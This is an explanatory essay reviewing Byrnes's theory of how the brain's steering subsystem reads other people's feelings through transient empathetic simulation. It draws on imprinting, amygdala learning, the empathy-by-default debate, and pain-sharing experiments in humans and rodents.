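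The learning rate matters here because people often think about feelings they don't have. A reader may represent a character's rage vividly while feeling only mildly angry. Suppose the connection from a feeling-concept to arousal starts at 0.9, and that in each of ten scenes the concept is fully active while the reader's own arousal is 0.1. With η at 0.1, the connection would fall to about 0.38, so reading a few novels could ruin the predictor. If learning stops during reading, the predictor still produces an output but the connection doesn't change. Byrnes later uses that output to explain how people react to one another's feelings.

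He compares the concept finder to a linear probe, a tool for studying artificial neural networks. To find out whether a language model represents the truth of a statement, for example, researchers feed it many statements they have labelled true or false. They record the activity h of one internal layer, then, without changing the model, fit weights v and a constant b so that v · h + b is high for true statements and low for false ones. If the probe also works on new statements, the layer contains information about truth that a weighted sum can extract, even though nobody decided in advance which neurons would represent it.

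In the brain, the Steering Subsystem would supply the labels. The concept finder would have to keep learning as the cortex's concepts changed, whereas researchers usually fit a probe to a finished network. The concept finder's output would also affect what the brain does next, while a probe only takes measurements. Both can learn to detect the wrong thing if it always occurs with the right one. If a child's heart raced only at the dentist's, for example, the concept finder might learn to respond to numb lips. More varied experience would correct the mistake.

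Byrnes thinks a second predictor of arousal, probably in the amygdala, uses sights and sounds to react to danger faster than a concept finder could. The concept finder would be more useful for planning, because it lets the Steering Subsystem react to how a plan is likely to feel.

### Evidence from the amygdala, dopamine and acetylcholine

Learning in the amygdala has good experimental support. *Population coding of valence in the basolateral amygdala* (Zhang and Li, 2018) found that as animals learned which cues predicted reward or punishment, the amygdala's responses to the cues came to resemble its responses to the reward or punishment itself. When the researchers reversed the pairings, the responses switched too. A short-term predictor should behave this way, although the result doesn't show that the amygdala uses this particular formula.

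In *Basolateral amygdala nucleus responses to appetitive conditioned stimuli*, Lee, Amir and colleagues (2016) compared trials in which rats responded to a reward cue with trials in which they didn't. Neuronal activity in the amygdala's basolateral nucleus mainly reflected what the rat did, not which cue it had received. This would make sense if the neurons carried a predictor's output, but it suggests that other inputs can override what the amygdala has learned about the cue.

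Signals from the brainstem can influence this learning. In *Phasic and Tonic Locus Coeruleus Stimulation Associated Valence Learning Engages Distinct Adrenoceptors*, researchers used light to activate the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem area that controls arousal, while rats learned about an odour. Short bursts recruited more of the amygdala cells that connect to the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, than steady stimulation did. This comparison used only three rats per group.

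Dopamine neurons are the best-known source of teaching signals. They tend to fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, much like the error in the formula. *Timing and expectation of reward* (2014) describes a computer model in which amygdala cells learn to connect cues with rewards and influence the midbrain's dopamine cells. The model shows that this arrangement could work, but not that the brain uses it. Byrnes's theory also requires separate teaching signals for arousal, fear, the social attention reflex and many other things. He thinks these signals probably pass through small groups of cells at the edge of the main dopamine area, but he isn't sure whether those cells carry the innate signal or the error.

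Neuroscientists have long linked acetylcholine to attention, so it is a natural candidate for controlling involuntary attention. The idea that the Steering Subsystem can use it to disconnect the cortex's feeling-concepts from the body has much less support. Byrnes suggests three ways to switch off learning: setting the error to zero, sending a separate signal that might also be acetylcholine, or letting cortical activity weaken when it is detached from the senses. He says he doesn't know which is right. He is equally unsure where the concept finder is, and mentions the medial prefrontal cortex, the cingulate cortex and the insula among other possibilities.

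### Imprinting in chicks

In filial imprinting, a newly hatched bird becomes attached to its mother or to whatever has taken her place. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes, like Cannell, suggests that a crude innate detector trains a more precise learned one. In his version, from 13 to 16 hours after hatching, a detector in a gosling's optic tectum sends a teaching signal to a short-term predictor dedicated to "mommy". The predictor then stops learning permanently, and its output can reward the gosling for staying near the object the predictor has learned to detect. Byrnes finds this plausible but says he hasn't read the research closely enough to know whether it is correct.

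The innate bias is well established. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* reports that chicks hatched in darkness approached points of light that moved like a walking animal, whether the animal was a hen or a cat. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, found that newly hatched chicks also approach red things and large things. McCabe (2026) writes in *Filial Imprinting* that chicks also prefer a model hen, but only after mild stimulation such as handling, and that a stuffed polecat attracts them as well. Like face detection in human newborns, the bias is too crude to identify an individual.

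The learning is quick. Researchers often train a chick with a rotating red box or blue cylinder lit from inside, then let it choose between the two. The preference score is

100 × (approach towards the familiar object) ÷ (total approach),

so 50 means no preference. Fifteen minutes of exposure can produce a preference that lasts at least two days. The bias still matters, because *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* notes that chicks imprint more strongly on objects that they already tend to approach.

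Much of the learning happens in a region of the chick's forebrain called the IMM. Removing it on both sides before training prevents imprinting. In one experiment, researchers stimulated the IMM with 1.5 or 4.5 electrical pulses per second for a total of five hours. The chicks later approached a light that flashed at the same rate as the pulses. This is strong evidence that the IMM can store what a chick becomes attached to.

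The innate bias seems to depend on a different mechanism from imprinting. McCabe describes a toxin that damages neurons using noradrenaline, a chemical relative of dopamine. It impairs imprinting at a dose that doesn't affect the chicks' preference for the model hen. This difference fits Byrnes's division between a fixed detector and a learned one. The location of the innate bias may fit less well, since *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* links the bias towards certain kinds of motion to the lateral septum, where Byrnes expects to find some short-term predictors.

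Young birds can imprint on a relation between objects, not just on a simple image. Ducklings imprinted on a pair of objects with the same shape later preferred new pairs whose shapes also matched, while those imprinted on two different shapes preferred new pairs that differed. This result is encouraging for a theory that needs innate drives to connect with abstract ideas.

The sensitive period is evidence that the brain can switch learning on and off. Thyroid hormones help determine when it occurs, though extra doses can't extend it beyond about ten days after hatching. Injecting the IMM with drugs that act on receptors for GABA, a mostly inhibitory transmitter, can suppress imprinting on the first day. Drugs with the opposite effects on those receptors can extend the sensitive period on the fourth day.

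Whether learning ever stops completely is less clear. *Parental behavior and newborn attachment in birds* (2023) calls imprinting irreversible. But in experiments that McCabe describes, chicks that saw a new object the day after training preferred the original one less, though longer training reduced this effect. Living with other chicks also weakened an attachment to a box or cylinder. A learning rate that falls gradually would fit these results better than one that drops to zero after a few hours, though the chicks may still have been within their sensitive period.

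Two other findings don't fit the simple formula. Early in imprinting, chicks go through a stage of preferring objects slightly different from the one they know, whereas a plain predictor should respond most to an exact match. They may have a separate drive towards mild novelty, which would help them learn what their mother looks like from different angles. Also, the number of IMM neurons that respond to the familiar object rises after training, falls, and rises again by the next day to about three times its original level. The second rise depends on sleep. Chicks that could rest soon after training later had an average preference score of 85. Chicks that researchers kept disturbing during those hours and let rest only later averaged 56, which was not clear evidence of any imprinting.

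None of these experiments shows that the optic tectum sends a teaching signal to the IMM. McCabe describes a simpler theory, in which the innate bias draws the chick towards its mother and the chick then learns her appearance by being near her. The pulse experiment fits this theory slightly better, since the chicks became attached to a flash rate even though no innate detector had picked out an object, but the pulses may have replaced the teaching signal. Researchers could compare the theories by activating the tectum's detector while a chick, kept at a fixed distance, looks at an object it would normally ignore. Byrnes's version predicts that the chick will become more attached to that object than it would from exposure alone.

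## Reading another person's feelings: transient empathetic simulation

A concept finder learns which of your feeling-concepts go with high arousal in your own body. Byrnes thinks the same component can indicate how somebody else feels if the cortex's feeling-concepts briefly stop tracking your body. He calls the resulting signal a transient empathetic simulation and proposes it as a solution to the symbol grounding problem for other people's feelings.

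### From Zoe's face to "she seems stressed"

Suppose you are calmly making tea at work when your colleague Zoe comes in, stressed about a presentation. Her face or voice sets off an innate detector, which triggers the social attention reflex. Your eyes and attention turn to Zoe, much as they would to a spider.

The reflex also turns attention away from the inside of your own body. An itchy bite does the opposite by making the cortex represent sensations from the skin. While you attend to your body, your feeling-concepts have to match its signals, so the concept for stress stays inactive if your heart is beating slowly. Once your attention leaves your body, your feeling-concepts instead match the rest of your current thought, which is about Zoe.

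Stress fits because, when you were stressed in the past, you noticed yourself talking fast and dropping things, and your cortex linked the feeling to those signs. It can now go from the signs to the feeling. Knowing that Zoe has to present in ten minutes could have the same effect even if she looked composed.

The concept finder then responds to the stress concept, as it learned to do when you were stressed yourself. A gate in the Steering Subsystem opens only while the reflex is active, and a signal that passes through it means "she seems stressed". This table uses invented numbers, with a value of 1 for the connection from the stress concept to the concept finder's output.

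| What you are attending to | Your arousal | Stress concept | Output | Gate | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your own calm body | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Closed | On |
| Zoe | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Open | Off |
| A talk you have to give tomorrow | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Closed | Off |

Looking at Zoe and imagining your own talk produce the same output, so the Steering Subsystem needs the gate to distinguish them.

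Learning has to be off while you look at Zoe for the same reason as when you read about a character's rage. Your own arousal is only 0.1, so if learning were on, the error would be −0.5, and each look at a stressed colleague would make the concept finder less sensitive to stress.

The signal exists alongside your own feelings about Zoe. In the older text of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, she is a tyrannical boss. The faster predictor of arousal, which uses sights and sounds, learns that talking to her is stressful and raises your arousal when she approaches. The concept finder responds to how she seems to feel. The Steering Subsystem can therefore register both that you are nervous and that she is relaxed.

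Byrnes thinks similar signals exist for pain, anger and happiness, each lasting a fraction of a second. He admits that even "simulation" may be too strong a word, since the theory needs only a learned association between Zoe and stress. He also doesn't know how the brain withdraws attention from the body. It might suppress the pathways that normally direct attention there, or it might use a separate system, perhaps involving serotonin.

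### Feelings, but not sights or thoughts

If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, you can work out what she sees, but your Steering Subsystem can't use that information because it has no concept of a saxophone. It does have innate signals for arousal, body temperature and goosebumps. Byrnes concludes that innate social reactions can depend on what we think another person feels, but not directly on what that person sees or thinks.

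This means that the contempt or irritation you imagine Rita feeling can trigger an innate reaction, but her belief that you are stupid can't do so by itself. The theory predicts that her remark will hurt less if you think she holds that belief without feeling anything about it.

The restriction applies only to information that comes from the cortex's learned concepts. An innate gaze detector, if people have one, would not need simulation to respond to where someone is looking.

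### How it differs from ordinary empathy

In *Against Empathy*, Prinz describes empathy as a vicarious emotion felt when reflecting on someone else's emotion. This kind of empathy often takes effort and at least a second or two. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes compares a transient simulation to recognising a chair, which happens almost at once whether you want it to or not.

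A transient simulation also needn't make you feel what the other person feels. If you are angry with someone, noticing that they are happy and calm can make you angrier. A commenter on one of Byrnes's posts describes coming from behind to beat a stronger opponent at a strategy game. He vividly imagines the opponent's dismay, and it makes him chuckle.

Byrnes thinks a transient simulation can turn into ordinary empathy. If the predictor's output is strong and lasts long enough, the Steering Subsystem starts to defer to it, and your arousal rises to match Zoe's. Her stress is now unpleasant for you too, so you want to help her or, like people with compassion fatigue, avoid her.

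Perspective-taking means working out what another person sees, knows or intends, and it doesn't require any feeling. For example, you might wonder whether Zoe can see the moon. Byrnes expects the social attention reflex to make this kind of thought less likely, if anything, because the reflex directs your attention to what you yourself see and hear.

In emotional contagion, you catch a feeling from someone else, as newborns may do when they cry on hearing another baby cry. Contagion changes your own state and doesn't require any idea of whose feeling it was. A transient simulation, by contrast, can leave your own state unchanged, and the gate connects the feeling to the other person.

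### Does empathy arise by default?

Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that evolution didn't have to build a special mechanism for empathy. If the cortex had separate concepts for oneself and other people, it would need at least twice the storage and twice the experience to learn them, so it is more efficient for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" to share much of the same neural pattern. Another part of the brain learns to predict reward from these patterns. It learns only from the person's own rewards, but because the patterns are similar, it also assigns a value to other people's pain and pleasure. Millidge regards this as an error of generalisation that evolution later strengthened in some situations and suppressed in others.

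*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* takes a similar view. It compares the brain to a program that stores its model of other people's emotions at the same memory address where it reads its own emotions.

Millidge's theory predicts that people will empathise more with those who resemble them, and he says they do. However, Byrnes's friend-enemy parameter would also favour members of one's own group, so this observation is weak evidence for either theory over the other. Millidge also expects nearly all mammals to have some empathy. A commenter objected that territorial mammals don't show it in general. Millidge could reply that evolution suppressed it in those species, but this reply would make his prediction hard to test.

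Byrnes agrees that the concepts overlap, and his own theory depends on it. But he argues in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the overlap doesn't produce lasting motivation, because learning corrects the mistaken expectation of reward. A child who loves tofu might expect to love feta, which looks similar, but will learn otherwise after one bite. In the same way, "I am eating tofu" and "Ahmed is eating tofu" have tofu in common, but only the first is followed by a taste and a full stomach. A baby who enjoys hugs might enjoy seeing someone else get one, but Byrnes doubts that the effect would last five minutes.

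The formula for a short-term predictor shows how the error would disappear. Suppose the connection from "someone is eating tofu" to predicted reward starts at 1, and you then watch Ahmed eat tofu again and again without getting any reward yourself. With a learning rate of 0.1, each occasion removes a tenth of what remains, so after 20 occasions the connection is

w₂₀ = (1 − 0.1)²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

In real life you would also eat tofu yourself. If you were the one eating half the time, and the predictor had no information about who was eating, the connection would hover around 0.5 and some empathy would remain. If the predictor also has inputs for "me" and "Ahmed", with connections that start at 0, then with enough practice the connections approach 0.67 for the shared concept, 0.33 for "me" and −0.67 for "Ahmed". These add up to 1 when you eat and 0 when Ahmed eats, so the empathetic reward disappears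 even though the shared concept keeps a strong connection.

Byrnes's argument therefore depends on the predictor having information about who is having the experience. In a comment on Millidge's essay, he considered a predictor without this information but thought the brain would have difficulty building it. His later concept finder comes close to such a predictor, since it takes its input from feeling-concepts rather than from concepts of people. It would still weaken in mixed cases if it kept learning, so Byrnes proposes that the Steering Subsystem switches learning off.

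Millidge first answers that some erasure does happen. He thinks people lose a lot of empathy with age and experience, and become desensitised to strong feelings they often see in others. Byrnes accepts that he might stop cringing if he saw people punched in the stomach every day, but suspects he would mostly be learning to direct his attention elsewhere. Millidge replies that this can't explain why pleasant empathy fades, since people should seek it out.

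To explain the empathy that remains, Millidge suggests that the brain passes the signal to another region, which detects whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and returns a positive or negative reward. This is reasonable, but accepting it means accepting much of Byrnes's point, because lasting empathy now needs an additional mechanism.

Byrnes suggests why a few reactions might survive even though they are usually false alarms. Suppose a flash at the edge of your vision precedes a blow to the stomach only 2% of the time. Tensing every time is still worthwhile because a false alarm does little harm, so the brain should learn very little from false alarms. If it learned equally from false alarms and real blows, the strength of the learned connection would settle near 0.02. If each false alarm had one-fiftieth of the effect of a real blow, it would settle near 0.5. This could explain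 why adults cringe when they see someone punched, but Byrnes doubts that it extends to caring about people. He guesses that the brain uses about 10,000 times more neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad than to decide whether to cringe, so it should be much better at recognizing false alarms when judging thoughts.

Another defence is that other people's happiness does predict one's own rewards. A commenter pointed out that the young of social species depend on others and may be more likely to get fed if they make someone smile. Byrnes replied that people don't keep childhood lessons that have stopped being true. He wasn't allowed to drive as a child, but he started driving without hesitation once he was old enough. He added that adolescents are notorious for not caring about their parents' well-being even while they depend on them. The commenter answered that kindness still brings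 rewards in adult life. That could preserve a habit of kindness, but it doesn't explain why people care about someone who is dying and can no longer do anything for them.

Another commenter argued that the easiest way to predict other people is to use your own mind to simulate being in their place, and that the simulation brings some of the feelings with it. In the thread *I expected quite different argument for empathy*, Byrnes compares this to using what you know about tofu to figure out how to pick up feta with a fork. If you dislike feta, the comparison won't make you want it, because the taste of tofu has nothing to do with how the fork goes in. He thinks the brain tracks whether the reasons for a good feeling still apply.

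The erasure argument is convincing for any predictor that can distinguish self from other and keeps learning. This matters for AGI because Millidge hoped that a machine with a learned reward model might develop some empathy for humans without anyone designing it. He agreed with commenters that strong optimisation would probably remove this empathy, in which case an engineer who wanted it to last would have to build something to protect it.

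### How the idea changed

Byrnes presented an early version of this idea in an October 2020 talk, *"Little glimpses of empathy" as the foundation for social emotions*. In his example, you are hurt and scared, and your friend Bob laughs when you tell him. Recognising the laugh activates some of the concepts involved in your own laughter, which gives you a glimpse of a playful mood. Byrnes proposed that an innate circuit detects this glimpse while you are in pain and makes you feel crushed or furious. His evidence was introspective. For example, he feels guiltiest about disappointing a friend at the moment he imagines the friend's disappointment.

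In the 2022 series, Byrnes used the example of watching someone get punched in the stomach. The thought partly overlaps with the thought of being punched oneself, so a predictor trained on punches one has received sends a weak signal to cringe. A footnote in the current text describes two problems. The Steering Subsystem has to distinguish this signal from the feelings that come with one's own plans, and something has to prevent learning from erasing the signal. Byrnes suggested that a predictor trained to detect attention to another human might solve both, but in his comments to Millidge the following year he still wasn't sure what the mechanism was.

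In April 2024, Byrnes tried a different solution in *Spatial attention as a “tell” for empathetic simulation?* When you notice your own anger, your attention is somewhere in your body, often your head. When you notice Zoe's anger, your attention is where Zoe is. The brainstem tracks where the body is, so the location of attention could reveal whose anger it was. But your own feelings about Zoe also come up while your attention is on her. He therefore added an "is-a-person" flag, which would be on when you thought about Zoe from your own point of view and off while you simulated her feelings.

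The idea didn't easily account for people who aren't present. Byrnes wasn't sure where attention would go if you imagined Zoe, and suggested it might be vaguely in front of you. He abandoned the proposal in September 2024 because he had found a theory he liked much better, but he still thinks the brainstem tracks a centre of attention in space.

The new theory, which Byrnes published that November, used a "thinking of a conspecific" flag. Unlike the earlier flag, it was on during the simulation, and it also drew attention away from the body. He no longer needed location to identify the simulation, because the flag helped create the conditions for it.

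In 2026 he renamed the flag the social attention reflex, by analogy with the startle reflex. A reflex is a brief, involuntary event that might occur once a second or more while Zoe is talking to you, whereas a flag could stay on for the whole conversation. In the brain, it should therefore appear as short bursts of activity rather than a steady signal.

### Could facial cues do the work directly?

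One reader suggested a simpler mechanism, in which innate circuits detect other people's feelings from their faces, including from microexpressions too brief for most people to notice consciously. The Steering Subsystem would then get this information without simulation.

Byrnes replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. If innate reactions depended mainly on seeing faces, people born blind should lack many of them. He also finds it implausible that microexpressions trigger important reactions many times a day without people learning to notice them. People quickly become aware of other things that set off innate reactions, such as sudden noises and balls flying at their faces. He thinks microexpressions are just the visible traces of a smile or grimace that someone is trying to hide.

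The reply about blindness is only an impression, and it doesn't rule out innate responses to sound, since people born blind can still hear sobs, laughter and an angry tone of voice. Cannell's list of innate stand-ins for other people's feelings included tone of voice as well as facial expressions. A short-term predictor could learn from such cues and later respond to a text message with no face or voice in it. Byrnes allows for something similar in rats, which might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. The recordings of colliculus neurons that respond to threatening and fearful faces also make it more plausible that a few expressions have a direct route.

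Another commenter doubted that people react to hidden feelings, and thought they might be reacting to imagined behaviour, such as a smile. Byrnes answered with a story about Alice, who has stolen his kettle and burns her fingers on it. He would be pleased even if she were alone at the time and then became a hermit whom nobody saw again. He also says that imagining Alice smiling because she is happy feels very different to him from imagining her smiling to hide her misery. The difference is hard to explain if the smile alone causes the reaction, although a predictor trained on smiles and sobs might learn to account for context.

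The commenter also mentioned social anxiety, in which many people dread judgements they would never make about anyone else. This suggests that they don't work out other people's feelings by consulting their own, which counts against a theory in which you imagine yourself in the other person's place. Byrnes's theory can accommodate it because any learned association, including a mistaken belief about what other people are like, can activate the concept of contempt.

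The two explanations differ on what trains the predictor. If it learns from other people's faces and voices, someone who has never felt a particular bodily sensation could still react innately to signs of it in others. If it learns from the person's own body, as Byrnes proposes, they should not have that reaction.

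## Testing whether brains simulate the feelings of others

If Byrnes is right, your reaction to Zoe's stress depends on a component that learned from your own stress. Some of the same neurons should then be active when you feel something and when you notice it in someone else. A readout of neural activity fitted to your own feelings should also work, at least roughly, for feelings you notice in others. And your reaction to someone else's feeling should come just as your attention shifts away from your own body.

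The theory would be hard to defend if the brain represented other people's feelings in entirely separate neurons from those it uses for its own, or if people who had never felt pain reacted normally to the pain of others. More often, the evidence fits both the theory and a simpler explanation. A rat that freezes when its neighbour squeaks may be simulating the neighbour's pain, but it may also have an inborn fear of squeaks or have learned that squeaks and shocks go together. Most of the experiments concern pain, which is easy to produce on demand, and the researchers were testing empathy in general rather than Byrnes's version of simulation.

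### Scans of felt and observed pain

In 2004 Tania Singer and colleagues scanned women whose partners sat beside the scanner. A signal indicated which of the two was getting a painful shock. According to *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations*, the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula became active in both cases, but only the woman's own pain activated the areas that map touch on the body. The women learned of their partner's pain from a signal, so an innate response to a grimace or a cry can't explain the shared activity.

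Scans are too coarse to show that the same neurons were active, since each point in the image combines the activity of millions of neurons. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* describes two objections to the idea of shared pain. The common activity might represent arousal or unpleasantness in general, or it might come from different fine patterns within the same region. *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from the Human Insula Are Not Specific* gives the first objection some support, because it found that the insula's electrical responses to painful stimuli are not specific to pain.

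The evidence on fine-grained patterns of brain activity is mixed. *Neural sources of empathy* (Zaki and Ochsner, 2013) cites a 2011 scanning study that found similar patterns for felt and observed pain. But Anjali Krishnan and colleagues (2016) trained one classifier on scans of people in pain and another on scans of people looking at pictures of injuries. Each classifier distinguished high from low pain in new people, but performed at chance on the other kind of pain. This counts against a theory in which a readout of one's own feelings also works on other people's. Byrnes could plausibly reply that scans blur together neighbouring neurons that do different things, but then scans can't confirm his theory either.

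Zaki and Ochsner raise another difficulty. Suppose you see a man crying and know that he has just won an Olympic gold medal. In a study with conflicting cues like these, people who relied on the face used the regions that respond to both felt and observed states. People who relied on the context used a different network, which includes the medial prefrontal cortex, and the shared regions became less active. Byrnes's theory also requires context to activate feeling-concepts, as Zoe's presentation does when she looks composed. He could place those concepts in the medial prefrontal cortex, one of the sites he has suggested for the concept finder, but then the overlap in the insula would no longer be evidence for his theory.

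### Placebos and people who feel no pain

Researchers can use placebos to change a person's own pain and see whether empathy changes with it. Markus Rütgen and colleagues (2015) gave some of their 102 participants a dummy painkiller. Those who felt less pain also reported less empathy for another person's pain, and their insula and cingulate cortex responded less. In a second experiment with 50 people, naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids, removed both effects.

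This is better evidence than overlap on a scan, because the researchers intervened. But it doesn't fully answer the objection about general unpleasantness. When Rütgen's group repeated the experiment in 2021 with unpleasant touch, the placebo also reduced people's own discomfort and their empathy for other people's. Naltrexone reversed the effect only for pain, so only part of what the placebo dulls seems to be specific to pain.

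Studying people born unable to feel pain is close to an ideal test, since they never had the signal that would train a pain predictor. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) found that such patients recognised pain in faces about as well as other people did. When the patients watched videos of injuries in which the victim did not visibly or audibly react, they gave lower pain ratings and had weaker emotional responses than other people. In a 2009 scanning study, the same group found that the patients' insula and cingulate cortex responded normally to observed pain.

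The normal scans are evidence against the idea that these regions respond to other people's pain because they have learned from one's own. They fit better with a general response to distress, which the patients know from grief, fear and disappointment. The weak reaction to silent injuries, however, is roughly what Byrnes should expect. The patients had spent their lives watching other people wince at cuts and burns, so a predictor trained on other people's faces ought to have learned that such injuries are bad. Having felt pain oneself evidently helps, but the ratings don't show whether it helps through a quick innate circuit or through ordinary imagination.

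### Recordings from inside the human insula

Electrodes avoid some of the blurring in brain scans. *Intracranial human recordings reveal association between neural activity and perceived intensity* (Soyman, Bruls and colleagues, 2022) studied seven epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The patients watched two-second clips of a woman's face as she received a shock, or of her hand as a belt struck it, and rated her pain. Activity rose with the rating at 27 of 85 sites in the insula, compared with about four expected by chance. The link appeared roughly 0.1 to 0.6 seconds after the shock or blow.

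Some sites tracked pain only in faces, some only in hands, and some in both. The hand clips matter most here because the patients had to infer the pain from the movement of the belt and hand, and an innate detector for grimaces would not be enough for that. The experiment shows that the insula tracks other people's pain, but it leaves open whether the insula uses the same code for one's own pain, because the patients did not receive any pain themselves.

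### Neurons for own and observed pain in rats

In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) implanted electrodes in 17 rats. They recorded from each rat while it watched another rat get shocks to its feet, while a laser painfully heated its own paws or tail, and while it heard a tone it had learned to fear.

They found 59 neurons that responded to the other rat's shocks. Of these, 28 also responded to the laser, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Fourteen of the 59 responded to the tone, but only 3 responded to both the laser and the tone. Most of the neurons that responded to both the shocks and the laser therefore weren't signalling general alarm, although the researchers recorded responses to the tone a day later and may have lost track of some cells overnight. The laser didn't make the rats squeak as shocks did, so the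 neurons weren't just responding to squeaking both times. *Distinct calcium responses distinguish itch- and pain-associated neurons* (Lee and Ko, 2026) likewise reports separate cingulate neurons for pain and itch in mice, which suggests that the region can represent particular feelings.

Carrillo and colleagues then fitted a weighted sum of 69 neurons' activity to the strength of the other rat's shocks. Without further training, the same sum tracked the strength of the laser, with a correlation of 0.66. Byrnes's concept finder has to work in the opposite direction, from the animal's own feelings to another's, where the correlation was only 0.13, indistinguishable from chance. It rose to 0.60 when Carrillo's team used only 11 neurons that had responded to both kinds of pain, but selecting neurons this way makes success much more likely.

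I think this asymmetry matters more for Byrnes than the overlap does.

When the fitting method learned from the laser, it used only four neurons, none of which carried information about the other rat's pain. A predictor that spread its connections more widely might do better. Suppose ten neurons are equally active during an animal's own pain and three of them also respond to another's. Under the learning formula for a short-term predictor, each connection grows to 0.1, so the animal's own pain produces an output of 1 and another's pain produces 0.3, which is faint but perhaps usable.

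To test whether the cingulate cortex is needed, the researchers injected it with muscimol in six rats and with salt water in eight others. The rats given muscimol froze much less than the others while watching shocks, but just as much when they heard the tone. The drug silenced every neuron in the area, so the result doesn't show that the shared neurons in particular cause the freezing.

Rats freeze robustly at another rat's shocks only if they have been shocked themselves. Sanders, Mayford and Jeste (2013), in *Empathic Fear Responses in Mice Are Triggered by Recognition*, found the same when comparing mice that had and hadn't received similar shocks a day earlier. This makes a purely inborn fear of squeaks unlikely. It fits a theory in which animals learn from their own bodies, but it fits ordinary fear conditioning equally well. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that a rat hears itself squeak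 while in pain, and that squeaks later activate its pain neurons. If so, the squeak could simply be a warning, and the rat wouldn't need to register that another rat is hurting. Carrillo and colleagues propose using the laser instead of shocks for the earlier experience. If those rats had never squeaked in pain but still reacted fully to another's shocks, the simple association would be wrong.

### Catching pain and relief

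Mice can also catch pain from each other that lasts longer than a moment. Smith, Asada and Malenka (2021), in *Anterior cingulate inputs to nucleus accumbens control the social transfer of pain*, found that healthy mice became more sensitive to touch after spending an hour with a companion in inflammatory pain. Mice also caught pain relief from a companion that had received morphine. Both effects depended on connections from the cingulate cortex to the nucleus accumbens, while catching fear required connections from the cingulate to the amygdala.

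Smell might explain why pain relief spreads between mice, whereas an innate response to distress calls doesn't. Wilke, in *Mice may ‘catch’ each other’s pain — and pain relief*, notes that the mice sniffed each other in the pain and relief experiments, whereas the fear tests relied on sight. In *Symposia Abstracts*, Andrey Ryabinin describes mice that became more sensitive to pain just from living in the same room as suffering mice in other cages. Odours seemed to be important. General stress is a poor explanation, because anti-anxiety medication didn't prevent the effect.

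The pathways partly fit Byrnes's theory, because he expects the cortex to send feeling-concepts to predictors in the striatum and amygdala. But a lasting change in sensitivity after an hour of company is emotional contagion rather than a transient simulation.

### Recordings from 2025 and 2026

The newest work has extended the search beyond the cingulate cortex. *Pupillometry and brain-wide c-Fos mapping uncover multimodal mirror emotional contagion related networks* used a protein that marks recently active cells to compare 169 brain regions in mice that received shocks, mice that watched and mice that did neither. Activity patterns in the shocked and watching mice partly overlapped. Each mouse was in only one group, so the method can't show whether any single neuron responds to both experiences.

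*Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (2026) reports that a group of cells in the central amygdala responded more strongly, and for longer, to a cagemate in pain than to a healthy mouse. The cells' activity rose again when the observer began to groom or lick its companion. According to UCLA Health, Fangmiao Sun and colleagues in Weizhe Hong's laboratory found that circuits that mice use to care for their pups also drive them to comfort distressed adults. This suggests the main alternative to simulation, which is that certain smells or postures could trigger parental care directly, so that a mouse could comfort a companion without representing what the companion feels.

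Hong's laboratory had earlier found behaviour that seems more precise than that. When Zhang and colleagues (2024) injected an irritant from bee venom into one of a mouse's paws, its companions licked that paw. They groomed a mouse stressed by restraint but did not lick its paws. The team detected no ultrasonic calls while the mice interacted, so such distress calls are an unlikely trigger. The observers might still have smelled the injury or copied the injured mouse, which was licking the same paw.

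### Rats that help

Decety, Norman and colleagues (2012), in *A neurobehavioral evolutionary perspective on the mechanisms underlying empathy*, review older experiments in which rats stopped pressing a lever for food if it also shocked a neighbour, and pressed a bar to lower a rat that was hanging in the air. Rats might do this because they simulate the other rat's pain and dislike it, or because they dislike squealing.

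In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues shut a rat in a small tube that its cagemate could open from outside. Rats learned to free their companions, and did so even when the two couldn't make contact afterwards, which is evidence that they weren't simply seeking company. When there was also a tube containing chocolate chips, they opened both and usually shared the chocolate. In later work, anti-anxiety medication reduced the helping, so the free rat's own distress seems to contribute to it.

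Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014) then varied who was in the tube. Rats freed strangers of their own strain but not strangers of an unfamiliar one, unless they had lived with a member of that strain. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped strangers of that strain but not of their own. A friend-enemy parameter that depends on experience would produce this pattern, but so would a preference for rats that smell familiar. Because trapped rats of every strain presumably show distress in similar ways, we learn little from the experiment about how rats detect that help is needed.

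Cristina Márquez and colleagues (2015) ran an experiment in which neither rat was in distress. One rat chose between a side of a maze where only it got food and a side where its partner got food too. Rats mostly chose the side that fed both, but only when the partner could show that it was trying to reach the food. If rats simulate each other's feelings, the partner's efforts activate the chooser's own concept of wanting food. A simpler explanation is that the chooser was avoiding trouble with its partner, since the rats investigated each other more after selfish choices.

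### Watching attention leave the body

Most of these experiments test whether one animal's feelings affect another's. Byrnes's theory, unlike its rivals, requires the observer to stop attending to its own body first. Researchers could test this in people with the heartbeat-evoked potential, a small change in scalp voltage after each heartbeat. Frederike Petzschner and colleagues (2019) found that this potential is larger when people attend to their heart than when they attend to a sound. Hirokata Fukushima and colleagues (2011) found that it also changes when people judge the feelings in a picture of someone's eyes instead of a physical feature. But they compared whole tasks, so they could have missed a brief dip at the moment of noticing a person.

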